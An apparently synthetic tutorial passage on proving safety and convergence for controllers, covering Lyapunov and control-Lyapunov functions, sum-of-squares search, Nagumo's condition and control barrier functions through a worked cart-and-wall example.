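# Safety and goal-convergence guarantees for model-based controllers, and why learned policies rarely have them

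## What does it mean to guarantee that a controller is safe and reaches its goal?

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that deals with making physical systems behave as intended, such as holding an aircraft level, keeping a furnace at temperature, or parking a robot in front of a shelf. A controller is a rule that turns measurements of the system into commands, such as a motor force, usually many times a second. When engineers derive a controller from equations of motion, they can often prove in advance that the system will stay out of dangerous states and end up where it should. Many newer robots instead use neural networks fitted to data, and these usually come with no such proof. This difference is easy to overstate or misread because words like "safe" and "guaranteed" have narrow technical meanings here, which can be stated using the example of a cart on a straight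 track.

### A cart near a wall

The track ends at a wall. Let $p$ be the cart's distance from the wall in metres and $v$ its velocity, negative when the cart rolls towards the wall. The cart should come to rest at $p = 1$, and any state with $p < 0$ is forbidden, since the cart would then be inside the wall. The pair $(p, v)$ is the *state*, the list of variables that, together with the inputs, fixes how the system moves next. Position alone would not do: a cart standing still one metre from the wall and a cart passing the same point at 3 m/s have very different futures. The *action* $u$ is the acceleration that the motor produces, at most 1 m/s² in either direction. The *dynamics* are the equations that tie these together:

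$$\dot p = v, \qquad \dot v = u + d, \qquad |u| \le 1.$$

The term $d$ is a disturbance, meaning anything the motor does not control, such as a slight slope or a gust of wind. Without $d$, the equation is Newton's second law for a unit mass. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the standard example of a "double integrator", so called because integrating acceleration twice gives position.

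Open-loop control drives the cart by a fixed timetable, such as accelerating for two seconds and then braking for two seconds. It fails when a gust pushes the cart off course, because the commands stay the same. A *policy*, or controller, maps the observed state to an action, so the command changes when the cart is off course. The *closed loop* is the cart together with the policy acting on it. Every guarantee discussed here is about the closed loop, because whether a controller is safe depends on the machine it drives.

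A simple policy for the cart is

$$u = -k_p\,(p - 1) - k_d\, v,$$

which acts like a spring pulling the cart to the goal plus a damper resisting its motion. Gammelli and colleagues work out what this does with no disturbance and no limit on the motor. The behaviour depends on two numbers, the eigenvalues

$$\lambda = -\tfrac{1}{2}k_d \pm \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{k_d^2 - 4k_p},$$

and the cart converges to the goal exactly when both have negative real parts, which happens when $k_p$ and $k_d$ are both positive. With $k_d = 0$ the cart swings back and forth forever.

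### Staying out and getting there

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the distinction between safety and liveness to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of computer programs. Safety means that "bad" things do not happen, and liveness means that "good" things, such as reaching a goal, eventually do. In control theory, safety usually corresponds to *forward invariance*. A set of states is forward invariant if a closed-loop system that starts in the set never leaves it. To prove a system safe, one finds a forward invariant set that contains no forbidden state.

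No policy can make the set of all cart states with $p \ge 0$ invariant, because a cart touching the wall and still rolling towards it will be through the wall an instant later. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, illustrates this with a cart that starts at the wall at the speed of light, though any speed towards the wall would do. The set has to leave room for braking. At full braking of 1 m/s² and with no disturbance, a cart rolling towards the wall at speed $|v|$ travels $v^2/2$ metres before it stops, which is 2 m at 2 m/s and 4.5 m at 3 m/s. So the largest set in which a policy can keep the cart consists of the states with $p \ge 0$ where the cart is either not approaching the wall or has $p \ge v^2/2$.

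The counterpart of liveness is *asymptotic stability*. The goal is asymptotically stable if states that start close to it stay close and also converge to it. Staying close is a separate requirement because in some systems every nearby start eventually converges, but some first move far from the goal, which is dangerous beside a wall. The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to the goal. Engineers usually prove convergence with a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that falls along every path, and invariance with a barrier function, which measures the margin left before the boundary.

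Neither safety nor convergence to the goal implies the other. If the cart is at rest with the motor off and no disturbance, it is safe but never reaches the goal. Switching the motor off isn't safe in general, because a cart already rolling towards the wall will hit it. The spring-and-damper policy with $k_p = 0.25$ and $k_d = 0.2$ converges but isn't safe. Both gains are positive, so the equations converge to the goal from every start, but the damping is weak enough for the cart to overshoot. Released at rest five metres from the wall and four metres from the goal, the cart overshoots the goal by about 53% of its starting distance from it, or 2.1 metres. The wall is only one metre past the goal, so in the equations the cart travels 1.1 metres into the wall before turning back and settling at the goal. The motor limit doesn't cause this, since the command never exceeds 1 m/s². With $k_d$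 raised to 1, a cart released at rest from the same place reaches the goal without overshooting.

*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) gives the same warning for robots in general, that asymptotic stability does not stop a robot from running through an obstacle on the way to its goal. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2020) points out that a system may have no way to reach its target except across an unsafe region, in which case no controller can both keep it safe and get it to the target.

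### What "in all situations" covers

The guarantee that people usually want is the conjunction. It takes four sets to write down: the starting states $X_0$, the disturbances $W$, the forbidden states $F$ and the goal $G$. With $x(t)$ for the state at time $t$, the claim is that

$$\text{for every } x(0) \in X_0 \text{ and every disturbance with } d(t) \in W \text{ at all times,}$$
$$x(t) \notin F \ \text{ for all } t \ge 0, \quad \text{and} \quad x(t) \to G \ \text{ as } t \to \infty.$$

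Meng and colleagues give a definition of this form, but also require $G$ to be asymptotically stable. They define a variant with a deadline, "reach-avoid-stay", in which there must be some time by which the system has reached the target set from every starting state, and after which it stays there.

$G$ is a set rather than a single point because a persistent disturbance can make it impossible to reach a point exactly. If a sloping track pushes the cart steadily at 0.05 m/s², the policy with $k_p = 0.25$ brings it to rest 20 centimetres from the target, where the spring term balances the push. This policy therefore cannot guarantee exact convergence under every small disturbance. A designer can accept a goal region large enough to include that resting point, or choose a policy that corrects for steady pushes.

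"In all situations" means only for all the states in $X_0$ and all the disturbances in $W$. A claim that holds for these sets also holds for any subsets of them, so enlarging either set makes the claim stronger. It also makes the claim harder to prove and, past some point, false. Suppose gusts can accelerate the cart by up to 0.5 m/s². In the worst case, a gust cancels half the braking, so a cart at 2 m/s needs four metres to stop instead of two, and some starting states must be removed from $X_0$. If gusts can exceed 1 m/s², the motor cannot hold even a stationary cart away from the wall, and the claim fails for every controller and every starting state. *Physical AI* makes the general point that no controller is robust to unspecified uncertainty of arbitrary magnitude.

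A wider $W$ is not always better, because a controller that must allow for extreme disturbances will be too cautious in ordinary ones. *Physical AI* notes that a vehicle too cautious to manoeuvre quickly may fail to avoid a collision. Partly for this reason, the strongest results come from places where people can keep the sets small. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the clearest successes so far tend to be robots in closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can tightly bound the environment and the tasks. Kim recommends that anyone claiming safety state the invariant set, the domain of states over which the claim holds, and whether it applies in continuous time or only when the controller samples its sensors. Many published claims would then look narrower, I suspect less because their theorems are wrong than because readers assume a larger domain than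 the theorems cover.

### Proofs, probabilities and test records

People use "guarantee" for claims of different strengths. The strongest is a proof that the controller never fails from any starting state in $X_0$ under any disturbance in $W$. The proof applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate, but within the model it rules out even rare failures.

A weaker claim bounds the probability of failure. The definition in *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Probabilistic Reach-Avoid-Stay Specifications using Stochastic Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2022) requires that, with at least a specified probability, the system both avoids the unsafe set forever and converges to the goal. This suits systems whose disturbances have no hard limit, such as wind, where any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. However, failures remain possible, and the guarantee depends on probabilities that someone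 has to specify. For example, the weakly damped cart, released from rest, hits the wall if it starts more than about 2.9 metres away. If starting distances are spread evenly between zero and three metres, it fails in about 3.4% of runs, so it is correct to call it "at least 96% safe". If the starting distances are instead between three and five metres, the same cart with the same controller fails every time. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which came out of a meeting of researchers in control, machine learning and formal verification, criticizes probabilistic guarantees because they can miss rare events and because they rest on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in practice.

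The weakest claim is a record of tests. If the same cart started from rest a thousand times, always between half a metre and two and a half metres from the wall, it would succeed every time, but it would hit the wall on its first run from three metres. Kim remarks that a system that has succeeded in a million trials can still fail on the next if nobody has proved invariance, and that robotics demonstrations often rest on ten to a hundred trials. Testing is still indispensable because it can expose faults in the model that no proof from that model would reveal. It can also be much more thorough than repeated demonstration. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, reviews methods that use simulation to search for disturbances that make a system fail, find the most likely failure, or estimate the probability of failure.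 A search that finds no failure does not prove that the system is safe, but an estimate of the failure probability with a valid statistical bound turns a test record into a stronger, probabilistic claim.

Some designs offer none of these guarantees, though their descriptions can sound as if they do. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes soft constraints, where a violation only adds a penalty to the objective, from probabilistic constraints and from hard constraints, which the system must always satisfy. A penalty for touching a wall encourages a policy to avoid the wall but doesn't guarantee that it will.

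### Where controllers come from

In model-based design, a person writes down equations for the system, with bounds on how wrong they may be, and derives a controller whose structure makes it easier to analyse. The spring-and-damper policy is simple enough that, in the idealised model, two inequalities, $k_p > 0$ and $k_d > 0$, prove convergence from infinitely many starts. Robust control extends this approach to imperfect models. Brunke and colleagues describe it as guaranteeing stability for disturbances whose bounds the designer specifies beforehand.

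Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The designer supplies a reward, a number that scores each step, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, which depends on the state and the action at that step, and $\gamma$, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. For the cart, the reward might fall with distance from the goal and drop sharply on contact with the wall. The trials often take place in a simulator. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, treat the two fields as working on one problem from different starting points. A control theorist typically writes the next state as a known or partly known function plus a disturbance and asks for convergence to a target; in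 reinforcement learning the next state is a random draw that depends on the current state and action, and the aim is a high average score. Their running example is a simulated two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah. The learning version of the task is to run as fast as possible, with no prescribed path, while the control version approximates each of six joints by a simple linear equation and makes its angle track a reference.

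Learning from demonstration needs no reward. Someone performs the task, often by operating the robot remotely, and the designer records what the robot observed and what the operator commanded. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, fits a policy that reproduces the recorded command for each recorded observation. For the cart, the designer would record a skilled driver stopping it a few hundred times and train a network to predict the driver's next command.

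Both kinds of learning are exposed to *distribution shift*, a difference between the states that a policy was trained on and those it meets in use. Sometimes the world supplies the difference, as when a cart trained on a level track meets a slope. The policy can also bring it about. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes how an early mistake by a cloned policy can take a robot into a state that the demonstrator rarely visited, where a further mistake is more likely. A careful driver never approaches the wall at 2 m/s from a metre and a half away, so the recordings contain no example of what to do there. (In that particular state, nothing would help.)

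These categories overlap a good deal. A model-based design can use data to build its model. Brunke and colleagues, for example, split the dynamics into a part known beforehand and a part to be learned. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) calls methods indirect if they first identify a model and then design from it, and direct if they fit the controller straight to data. A learned policy can also gain a proof during or after training. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) notes that learned policies do not inherently carry guarantees about the closed loop, and trains neural controllers jointly with a certificate that a computer can check.

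## How does a designer prove that a controller reaches its goal?

The eigenvalue test used for the spring-and-damper policy works only for linear equations, and most machines are not linear. Even a pendulum with friction has no practical formula for its angle as a function of time (Tedrake, *Underactuated Robotics*, 2024). Simulation can't provide a guarantee either, because each run traces only one of infinitely many possible paths. Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 doctoral dissertation gave a way to obtain a guarantee without calculating the paths, by finding one quantity that decreases along all of them.

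### A quantity that always falls

Measure the state $x$ from the goal, so that the goal is $x = 0$, and write the closed loop as $\dot x = f(x)$. A Lyapunov function is a smooth function $V$ that meets three conditions:

$$V(0) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \neq 0,$$
$$\dot V(x) = \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x) < 0 \ \text{ for } x \neq 0,$$
$$V(x) \to \infty \ \text{ as } \ \|x\| \to \infty.$$

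If such a function exists, the goal is asymptotically stable and the closed loop converges to it from every starting state. Checking the second condition requires the equations of motion but not their solutions, because at each state $f$ gives the direction of motion and the gradient $\nabla V$ gives the change in $V$ along that direction.

Along any path, $V$ keeps falling but cannot drop below zero, so it levels off at some value $L$. Suppose $L$ were positive. The state would then stay forever among the states where $V$ lies between $L$ and its starting value. By the third condition, these states form a bounded region, which does not contain the goal. Over that region $\dot V$ has a largest value, a negative number $-m$, so $V$ would fall by at least $m$ every second and eventually turn negative, which is impossible. So $L = 0$, and because $V$ is zero only at the goal, the state converges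 to the goal. A path that starts close to the goal also stays close, because $V$ starts small and never rises.

### The cart arrives, through the wall

For the cart, let $e = p - 1$ be its position relative to the goal. If we ignore the disturbance and, for now, the limit on the motor, and set both gains to one, then $u = -e - v$. A first guess for $V$ is energy, $\tfrac12 e^2 + \tfrac12 v^2$. Its rate of change is $-v^2$, which is zero whenever the cart is at rest, even away from the goal, so the second condition fails. But since $V$ never rises, LaSalle's theorem still guarantees that the state converges to the largest invariant set on which $\dot V = 0$. A cart at rest away from the goal starts moving again at once, so that set contains only the goal.

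A better choice of $V$ avoids the extra step:

$$V = \tfrac32 e^2 + ev + v^2 = \left(v + \tfrac12 e\right)^2 + \tfrac54 e^2.$$

The second form shows that $V$ is positive away from the goal. Since $\dot e = v$ and $\dot v = -e - v$,

$$\dot V = 3ev + v^2 + (e + 2v)(-e - v) = -e^2 - v^2,$$

which is negative everywhere except at the goal. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, uses the same function for a damped mass on a spring, which obeys the same equations. The calculation also gives a speed. Because $e^2 + v^2$ is always at least $0.55\,V$, the value of $V$ at least halves every 1.3 seconds.

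Suppose the cart starts at rest ten metres from the wall and nine metres from the goal. Like the weakly damped cart described earlier, it converges but isn't safe. Its overshoot is about 16% of nine metres, or 1.47 metres, but the wall is only one metre past the goal, so the cart hits it after 2.9 seconds at 1.4 m/s. By then $V$ has dropped from 121.5 to about 4.9, and in the equations it keeps dropping while the cart is inside the wall. The proof is still correct, because none of its three conditions involves the wall.

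The first command in that run is 9 m/s², nine times what the original motor can deliver. With the limit of 1 m/s² restored, the overshoot grows to about 2.6 metres, and the calculation of $\dot V$ holds only where the policy commands no more than 1 m/s². Part of the result can be kept by restricting it to a *sublevel set*, the set of all states where $V$ is at most some number. A path that starts in a sublevel set cannot leave it as long as $V$ falls throughout the set. On the set $V \le 5/6$, the command never exceeds 1 m/s², so this set lies inside the region of attraction. It includes starts at rest within about 75 centimetres of the goal.

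That is a very cautious estimate. The limited cart in fact converges from every start, but proving it takes a different function:

$$W = \tfrac12 v^2 + \varphi(e + v), \qquad \varphi(s) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 s^2 & |s| \le 1 \\ |s| - \tfrac12 & |s| > 1. \end{cases}$$

Its rate of change is $-u^2$, and convergence to the goal then follows from LaSalle's theorem. So when a particular $V$ fails to prove convergence, the problem may be the choice of $V$ rather than the controller.

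### Linear systems and the regulator

For a linear closed loop $\dot x = Ax$, there is no need to guess. Take $V = x^\top P x$ with a symmetric matrix $P$. Lyapunov's conditions become

$$P \succ 0, \qquad PA + A^\top P \prec 0,$$

where $\succ 0$ means that the quadratic form is positive for every nonzero $x$, and $\prec 0$ that it is negative. Every stable linear system has such a $P$. To find one, the designer picks any $Q \succ 0$ and solves $PA + A^\top P = -Q$, which is a set of ordinary linear equations. The cart's certificate comes from this recipe. Writing $V = a e^2 + 2b\,ev + c v^2$ and taking $Q$ to be the identity gives $2b = 1$, $2(c - b) = 1$ and $a = b + c$, so $b = \tfrac12$, $c = 1$ and $a = \tfrac32$.

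One certificate can also cover a whole family of systems. If the motor delivers $\beta$ times the commanded acceleration and $\beta$ isn't known exactly, the same $V$ still falls everywhere for any $\beta$ between 0.7 and 13, even if $\beta$ varies during the run. Tedrake calls such a $V$ a common Lyapunov function and warns that the test is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the cart converges for every constant positive $\beta$, including values below 0.7.

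The *linear quadratic regulator* delivers a controller and its certificate in one calculation. The designer chooses a cost that penalises distance from the goal and effort,

$$\int_0^\infty \left(x^\top Q x + u^\top R u\right) dt,$$

and asks for the policy that minimises it. For a linear system the best policy is linear, $u = Kx$. The *cost-to-go*, which is the total cost still to come from state $x$ under that policy, is quadratic: $J^*(x) = x^\top P^* x$. The matrix $P^*$ solves an algebraic Riccati equation, for which standard software exists. As Vernade and colleagues point out, $J^*$ is itself a Lyapunov function. Whatever the system pays in the next instant is no longer still to come, so the cost-to-go falls at exactly the rate at which cost accrues. With the cost $e^2 + v^2 + u^2$, the cart's regulator and its cost-to-go are

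$$u = -e - \sqrt3\, v, \qquad J^* = \sqrt3\, e^2 + 2ev + \sqrt3\, v^2, \qquad \dot J^* = -(e^2 + v^2 + u^2).$$

With a strong enough motor, this cart overshoots the goal by only 0.4% of its starting distance, or about four centimetres from a nine-metre start, and doesn't hit the wall. The cost function doesn't include the wall, so the cart avoids it only as a side effect of the weights. If the designer drops the penalty on velocity, the overshoot rises to 4.3%, and a cart released more than about 23 metres from the goal hits the wall.

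The regulator has well-known robustness margins and is also useful for nonlinear systems. A designer can linearise a nonlinear machine around its goal, compute the regulator, and test whether $J^*$ is a Lyapunov function for the original nonlinear equations over some region. Finding the nonlinear system's true optimal cost-to-go is much harder, because it must fall at an exactly prescribed rate at every state. A Lyapunov function must fall but can do so at any rate, which Tedrake gives as the reason certificates are often easier to find than optimal controllers.

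### From certificate to controller

So far the controller came first, or arrived together with the certificate. A *control-Lyapunov function* reverses the order. It is a function $V$, positive away from the goal and growing without bound, such that at every state other than the goal *some* action makes it fall. Many machines have the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, in which the action enters linearly. With a single input,

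$$\dot V = a(x) + b(x)\,u, \qquad a = \nabla V \cdot f, \quad b = \nabla V \cdot g.$$

Where $b \neq 0$, a large enough push in the right direction makes $V$ fall. Where $b = 0$, the action has no effect on $V$, so $V$ must fall regardless of the action. The only requirement is therefore that $a < 0$ wherever $b = 0$, except at the goal. For the cart without a motor limit and the $V$ above, $a = 3ev + v^2$ and $b = e + 2v$. On the line $e = -2v$, where $b = 0$, $a = -5v^2$. This is negative away from the goal, so $V$ meets the requirement.

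Zvi Artstein proved in 1983 that a system of this form has a differentiable control-Lyapunov function exactly when it has a stabilising feedback law that is well behaved (locally Lipschitz) everywhere except perhaps at the goal. His proof did not construct the law. Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, supplied an explicit one:

$$u = -\frac{a + \sqrt{a^2 + b^4}}{b} \ \text{ if } b \neq 0, \qquad u = 0 \ \text{ if } b = 0.$$

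Substituting the control law gives $\dot V = -\sqrt{a^2 + b^4}$, which is negative at every state except the goal. The law is also continuous at the goal if small actions are enough to decrease $V$ at states near the goal.

Krstić and Bhan (2026), in *Families of Control-Cost-Parametrized Inverse-Optimal Universal Stabilizers*, complain that the formula leaves an engineer who wants to shape the machine's behaviour with "not a single knob to turn". An older alternative by Freeman and Kokotović takes the smallest action that makes $V$ fall at a rate the designer chooses. Krstić and Bhan build on such laws. The designer picks a penalty on control effort, and their construction returns a stabilising law that is optimal for that penalty combined with a cost on the state. The construction determines the state cost. The basic formula also doesn't account for motor limits, although other researchers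 have derived versions for bounded inputs.

Some systems have no differentiable control-Lyapunov function. Sontag's example is a shopping cart whose back wheels cannot slip sideways. The cart can reach any position and heading by manoeuvring, but no continuous feedback law can steer it to a chosen position and heading from all nearby states, because somewhere the law must switch abruptly between turning left and turning right. By Artstein's theorem, the cart therefore has no such function. Clarke, Ledyaev, Sontag and Subbotin proved that a discontinuous feedback law can steer a system to its goal whenever open-loop commands can do so without large excursions.

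### Backstepping and sum-of-squares search

All this assumes that someone has a suitable $V$. *Backstepping*, which Petar Kokotović and others developed around 1990, builds one in layers. On the cart it goes as follows. Pretend first that the designer can set the velocity directly. Then $v = -e$ would do, since $\tfrac12 e^2$ would fall at rate $e^2$. The motor actually sets the acceleration, so the velocity will differ from this ideal by some error $z = v + e$. Add the error to the certificate, $V = \tfrac12 e^2 + \tfrac12 z^2$, and differentiate:

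$$\dot V = -e^2 + z\,(e + v + u).$$

The action now appears in the bracket, and choosing $u = -2e - 2v$ turns the bracket into $-z$. This gives $\dot V = -e^2 - z^2$, so the designer has both a controller and its proof. If the motor responded with a lag, the same step would treat the acceleration as the pretended input and add one more error term. The method works for nonlinear chains of any length. Each equation must involve only the variables up to the next one in line, and that next variable must always have some influence, but many systems do not have this structure.

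*Sum-of-squares programming* uses a computer to search for $V$. It applies when the equations of motion are polynomials. Tedrake shows that most robots can be described this way by replacing the sine and cosine of each joint angle with two variables $s$ and $c$ that satisfy $s^2 + c^2 = 1$. The designer writes $V$ as a polynomial of fixed degree with unknown coefficients, and needs both $V$ and $-\dot V$ to be positive away from the goal. Testing whether a polynomial is ever negative is intractable in general, even at degree four, as Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013) explain in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*. The method therefore requires each polynomial to be a sum of squares of other polynomials, which is a stricter condition but easier to check. Finding coefficients that satisfy it is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

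One of Tedrake's examples, which comes from Parrilo, is the system

$$\dot x_0 = -x_0 - 2x_1^2, \qquad \dot x_1 = -x_1 - x_0 x_1 - 2x_1^3.$$

The solver returns $V = x_0^2 + 2x_1^2$. Anyone can check the answer by hand, because

$$-\dot V = 2\left(x_0 + 2x_1^2\right)^2 + 4x_1^2.$$

Real robots rarely converge from every state, so it is more useful to certify a region from which they do. To show that $V$ falls wherever $V \le \rho$, the computer looks for a second sum-of-squares polynomial $\lambda$ that makes $-\dot V + \lambda\,(V - \rho)$ a sum of squares. Inside the region the added term is never positive, so $-\dot V$ must be non-negative there. With $V$ fixed, this is again a semidefinite program. If the computer has to find $V$ and $\lambda$ together, the unknowns multiply each other and the problem is no longer convex. Tedrake handles this by alternately fixing one and improving the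 other, which usually works well but may miss the best answer.

### Why there is no general recipe

Mathematicians have known since the mid-twentieth century that every asymptotically stable system with reasonably smooth equations has a Lyapunov function. The converse theorems that establish this rarely help a designer, because they give little guidance on finding one. Vernade and colleagues describe constructing Lyapunov functions as hard work that requires skill and experience, and much of the literature on adaptive control consists of such constructions.

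Part of the difficulty is computational. Ahmadi and Parrilo proved that deciding whether a system with cubic equations is asymptotically stable is strongly NP-hard, so no efficient method can settle every case unless P = NP. Vladimir Arnold conjectured that no algorithm can decide stability for all polynomial systems of high enough degree and dimension, and that question is still open.

A sum-of-squares search can also fail because it is looking among the wrong functions. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo gave the best-known example in *A globally asymptotically stable polynomial vector field with no polynomial Lyapunov function* (2011):

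$$\dot x = -x + xy, \qquad \dot y = -y.$$

Here $y$ decays by itself, and once it is below one $x$ decays too, so every path ends at the origin. Before that, $x$ can grow very large, reaching about 810 from $(1, 10)$ and about 8.9 million from $(1, 20)$. Ahmadi's thesis, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), proves that no polynomial $V$ works by comparing its values at two points on a path. A path that starts at $(k, \alpha k)$ later passes through $(e^{\alpha(k-1)}, \alpha)$. For a suitable fixed $\alpha > 0$, $V$ grows like a power of $k$ at the first point and exponentially at the second, so for large $k$ it must rise somewhere between them.

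*A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) cites $V = \log(1 + x^2) + y^2$ as a certificate for the Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo system. The logarithm slows the function's growth in $x$, though a quadratic is enough close to the origin. The paper also constructs a degree-seven system for which no polynomial certificate works, even locally. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses the Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo system as a test case for neural-network certificates.

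A stable homogeneous polynomial system, in which every term has the same degree, does not always have a polynomial Lyapunov function. Ahmadi had conjectured that it does, but *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (Liu and Fitzsimmons, 2026) gives a cubic counterexample in two variables, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the paper's main result. The state spirals inwards, but during each half-turn its distance from the origin grows 34-fold at one stage, yet ends up 23 times smaller than at the start. No polynomial varies sharply enough with direction to keep decreasing along this path, but a ratio of two polynomials does. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) proved that every stable homogeneous polynomial system has such a certificate, which semidefinite programming can find.

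### Choosing the controller and the certificate together

These negative results apply to someone who is given a finished closed loop and must decide whether it is stable, but a designer can change the loop. If the Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo system had a motor acting on $x$, so that $\dot x = -x + xy + u$, the designer could set $u = -xy$ to cancel the $xy$ term. The designer could then prove convergence in one line using $x^2 + y^2$ as the Lyapunov function, provided the model of the canceled term was accurate.

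The cart shows the same advantage more generally. To certify a fixed policy, one must show that $a + b\,u(x)$ is negative over the whole plane of positions and velocities. A designer who can choose the action only has to check that $a$ is negative on the line where $b = 0$, and can pick any action that makes $V$ fall everywhere else. Tedrake remarks that designing a controller and certificate together is often more tractable than certifying an arbitrary controller, and both the regulator and backstepping take this joint approach.

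Ahmadi and Parrilo showed that deciding whether any stabilising control law exists is also strongly NP-hard. When a computer searches for the controller and $V$ together, the controller's unknown coefficients multiply those of $V$, which again makes the problem nonconvex. But a designer does not have to solve every instance. They need only one controller with a proof that it works, and can discard any candidate for which they find no proof, however well it performs.

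## How does a designer prove that a controller stays safe?

Lyapunov's conditions do not involve the wall, so safety needs a separate proof. The designer must show more than that the cart is clear of the wall now, because a cart ten metres away may already be unable to avoid hitting it.

Suppose the cart is rolling towards the wall at speed $|v|$ and its motor can produce an acceleration of at most $u_{\max}$. Under full braking it loses $u_{\max}$ of speed every second, so it stops after $|v|/u_{\max}$ seconds. Its average speed over that time is $|v|/2$, so it travels $v^2/(2u_{\max})$ metres. It therefore stops in time if

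$$p \ \ge\ \frac{v^2}{2u_{\max}}.$$

No other sequence of commands can do better. Since the acceleration never exceeds $u_{\max}$, the cart's distance from the wall after $t$ seconds is at most $p - |v|t + \tfrac12 u_{\max}t^2$. At $t = |v|/u_{\max}$, this bound equals $p - v^2/(2u_{\max})$. If the bound is negative, the cart has hit the wall by then, whatever the motor does.

With $u_{\max} = 1$ m/s² and $p = 10$ m, a cart approaching at 4 m/s needs 8 metres to stop, so it can stop before the wall. At 5 m/s it needs 12.5 metres, so even if it brakes fully from the start, it hits the wall 2.8 seconds later at 2.2 m/s.

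In *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems*, Cohen, Molnar and Ames (2024) call the set of states that currently break no rule the constraint set. They call a set safe if some controller can keep the system in it for all future time. For the cart, the constraint set is $p \ge 0$, and the largest safe set also requires enough room to brake. For more complicated machines, the hard part is finding a safe set and a controller that keeps the machine in it.

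### Nagumo's condition

It helps to describe the set by a single function $h$ that is positive inside, zero on the boundary and negative outside. For the cart, a natural choice is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

$$h(p, v) = \begin{cases} p & v \ge 0 \\[2pt] p - \dfrac{v^2}{2u_{\max}} & v < 0. \end{cases}$$

A path can leave the set only by crossing the boundary. In 1942 the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo worked out what has to hold there. In modern notation, for a closed loop $\dot x = f(x)$, the set is forward invariant exactly when

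$$\dot h(x) = \nabla h(x)\cdot f(x) \ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{at every } x \text{ with } h(x) = 0.$$

In words, the margin must not be shrinking wherever it is zero. As with a Lyapunov function, a designer can check this without solving the equations of motion.

The first theorem in Nagumo's original paper, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, does not use $h$. It requires that the direction of motion at each point of a closed set lead to further points of the set. This guarantees only that at least one path from each point stays inside the set for a while. If $f$ is smooth enough that each starting state has a single path, that path stays inside.

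The version with $h$ also requires $\nabla h$ to be nonzero on the boundary. Konda, Ames and Coogan show why in *Characterizing Safety* with the example $h = x^3$ and $\dot x = -1$. At the boundary $x = 0$, $\dot h = -3x^2 = 0$, which passes the test, but the state still leaves the set.

When the cart is approaching the wall, $\dot h = -|v|\,(1 - u/u_{\max})$. On the boundary this is non-negative only if $u = u_{\max}$, so the cart must brake fully there. Nagumo's condition doesn't restrict the controller in the interior of the set, so a controller could satisfy it by driving freely until the margin reaches zero and then braking fully. But even a slight delay in braking would then make the cart hit the wall.

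### Control barrier functions

One remedy is to require $\dot h \ge 0$ throughout the set, as some earlier barrier methods did. This is too strict for the cart, because it would have to brake fully whenever it moved towards the wall and so could not cruise towards a goal at $p = 1$ from further away.

*Control barrier functions*, in the form that Ames and colleagues describe, are a compromise. They apply to systems of the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if, at every state in the region considered, some permitted action $u$ satisfies

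$$\underbrace{\nabla h \cdot f(x)}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\nabla h \cdot g(x)\,u}_{\text{action}} \ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

The left side is $\dot h$, split into the part that happens regardless of the action and the part that the action contributes. On the right, $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$ that sets how fast the margin $h$ may shrink. The system may approach the boundary quickly while $h$ is large, but the permitted speed falls as $h$ shrinks, and at $h = 0$ the inequality becomes Nagumo's condition. If $\alpha(h) = ah$, where $a$ is a positive constant, the inequality implies $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-at}$, so a margin that starts positive never reaches zero.

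The main theorem is that, if $h$ is a control barrier function and $\nabla h \neq 0$ on the boundary, any Lipschitz continuous controller whose actions satisfy the inequality keeps the set forward invariant. (Lipschitz continuity rules out sudden jumps in the command as the state changes.) If suitable actions also exist outside the set, these controllers drive the state back towards the set after a disturbance pushes it out. No such actions exist for the cart, because once it has too little room to brake, it can't regain that room before it hits the wall.

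Ames and colleagues also give a converse. If some controller can keep a closed and bounded set invariant, and $\nabla h$ is nonzero on the set's boundary, then $h$ satisfies the inequality on that set for a suitable $\alpha$. Designers therefore lose little by using this condition, and the hard part is finding $h$.

For the cart approaching the wall, with $u_{\max} = 1$ and $\alpha(h) = ah$, the inequality works out as

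$$u \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{a\,h}{|v|}.$$

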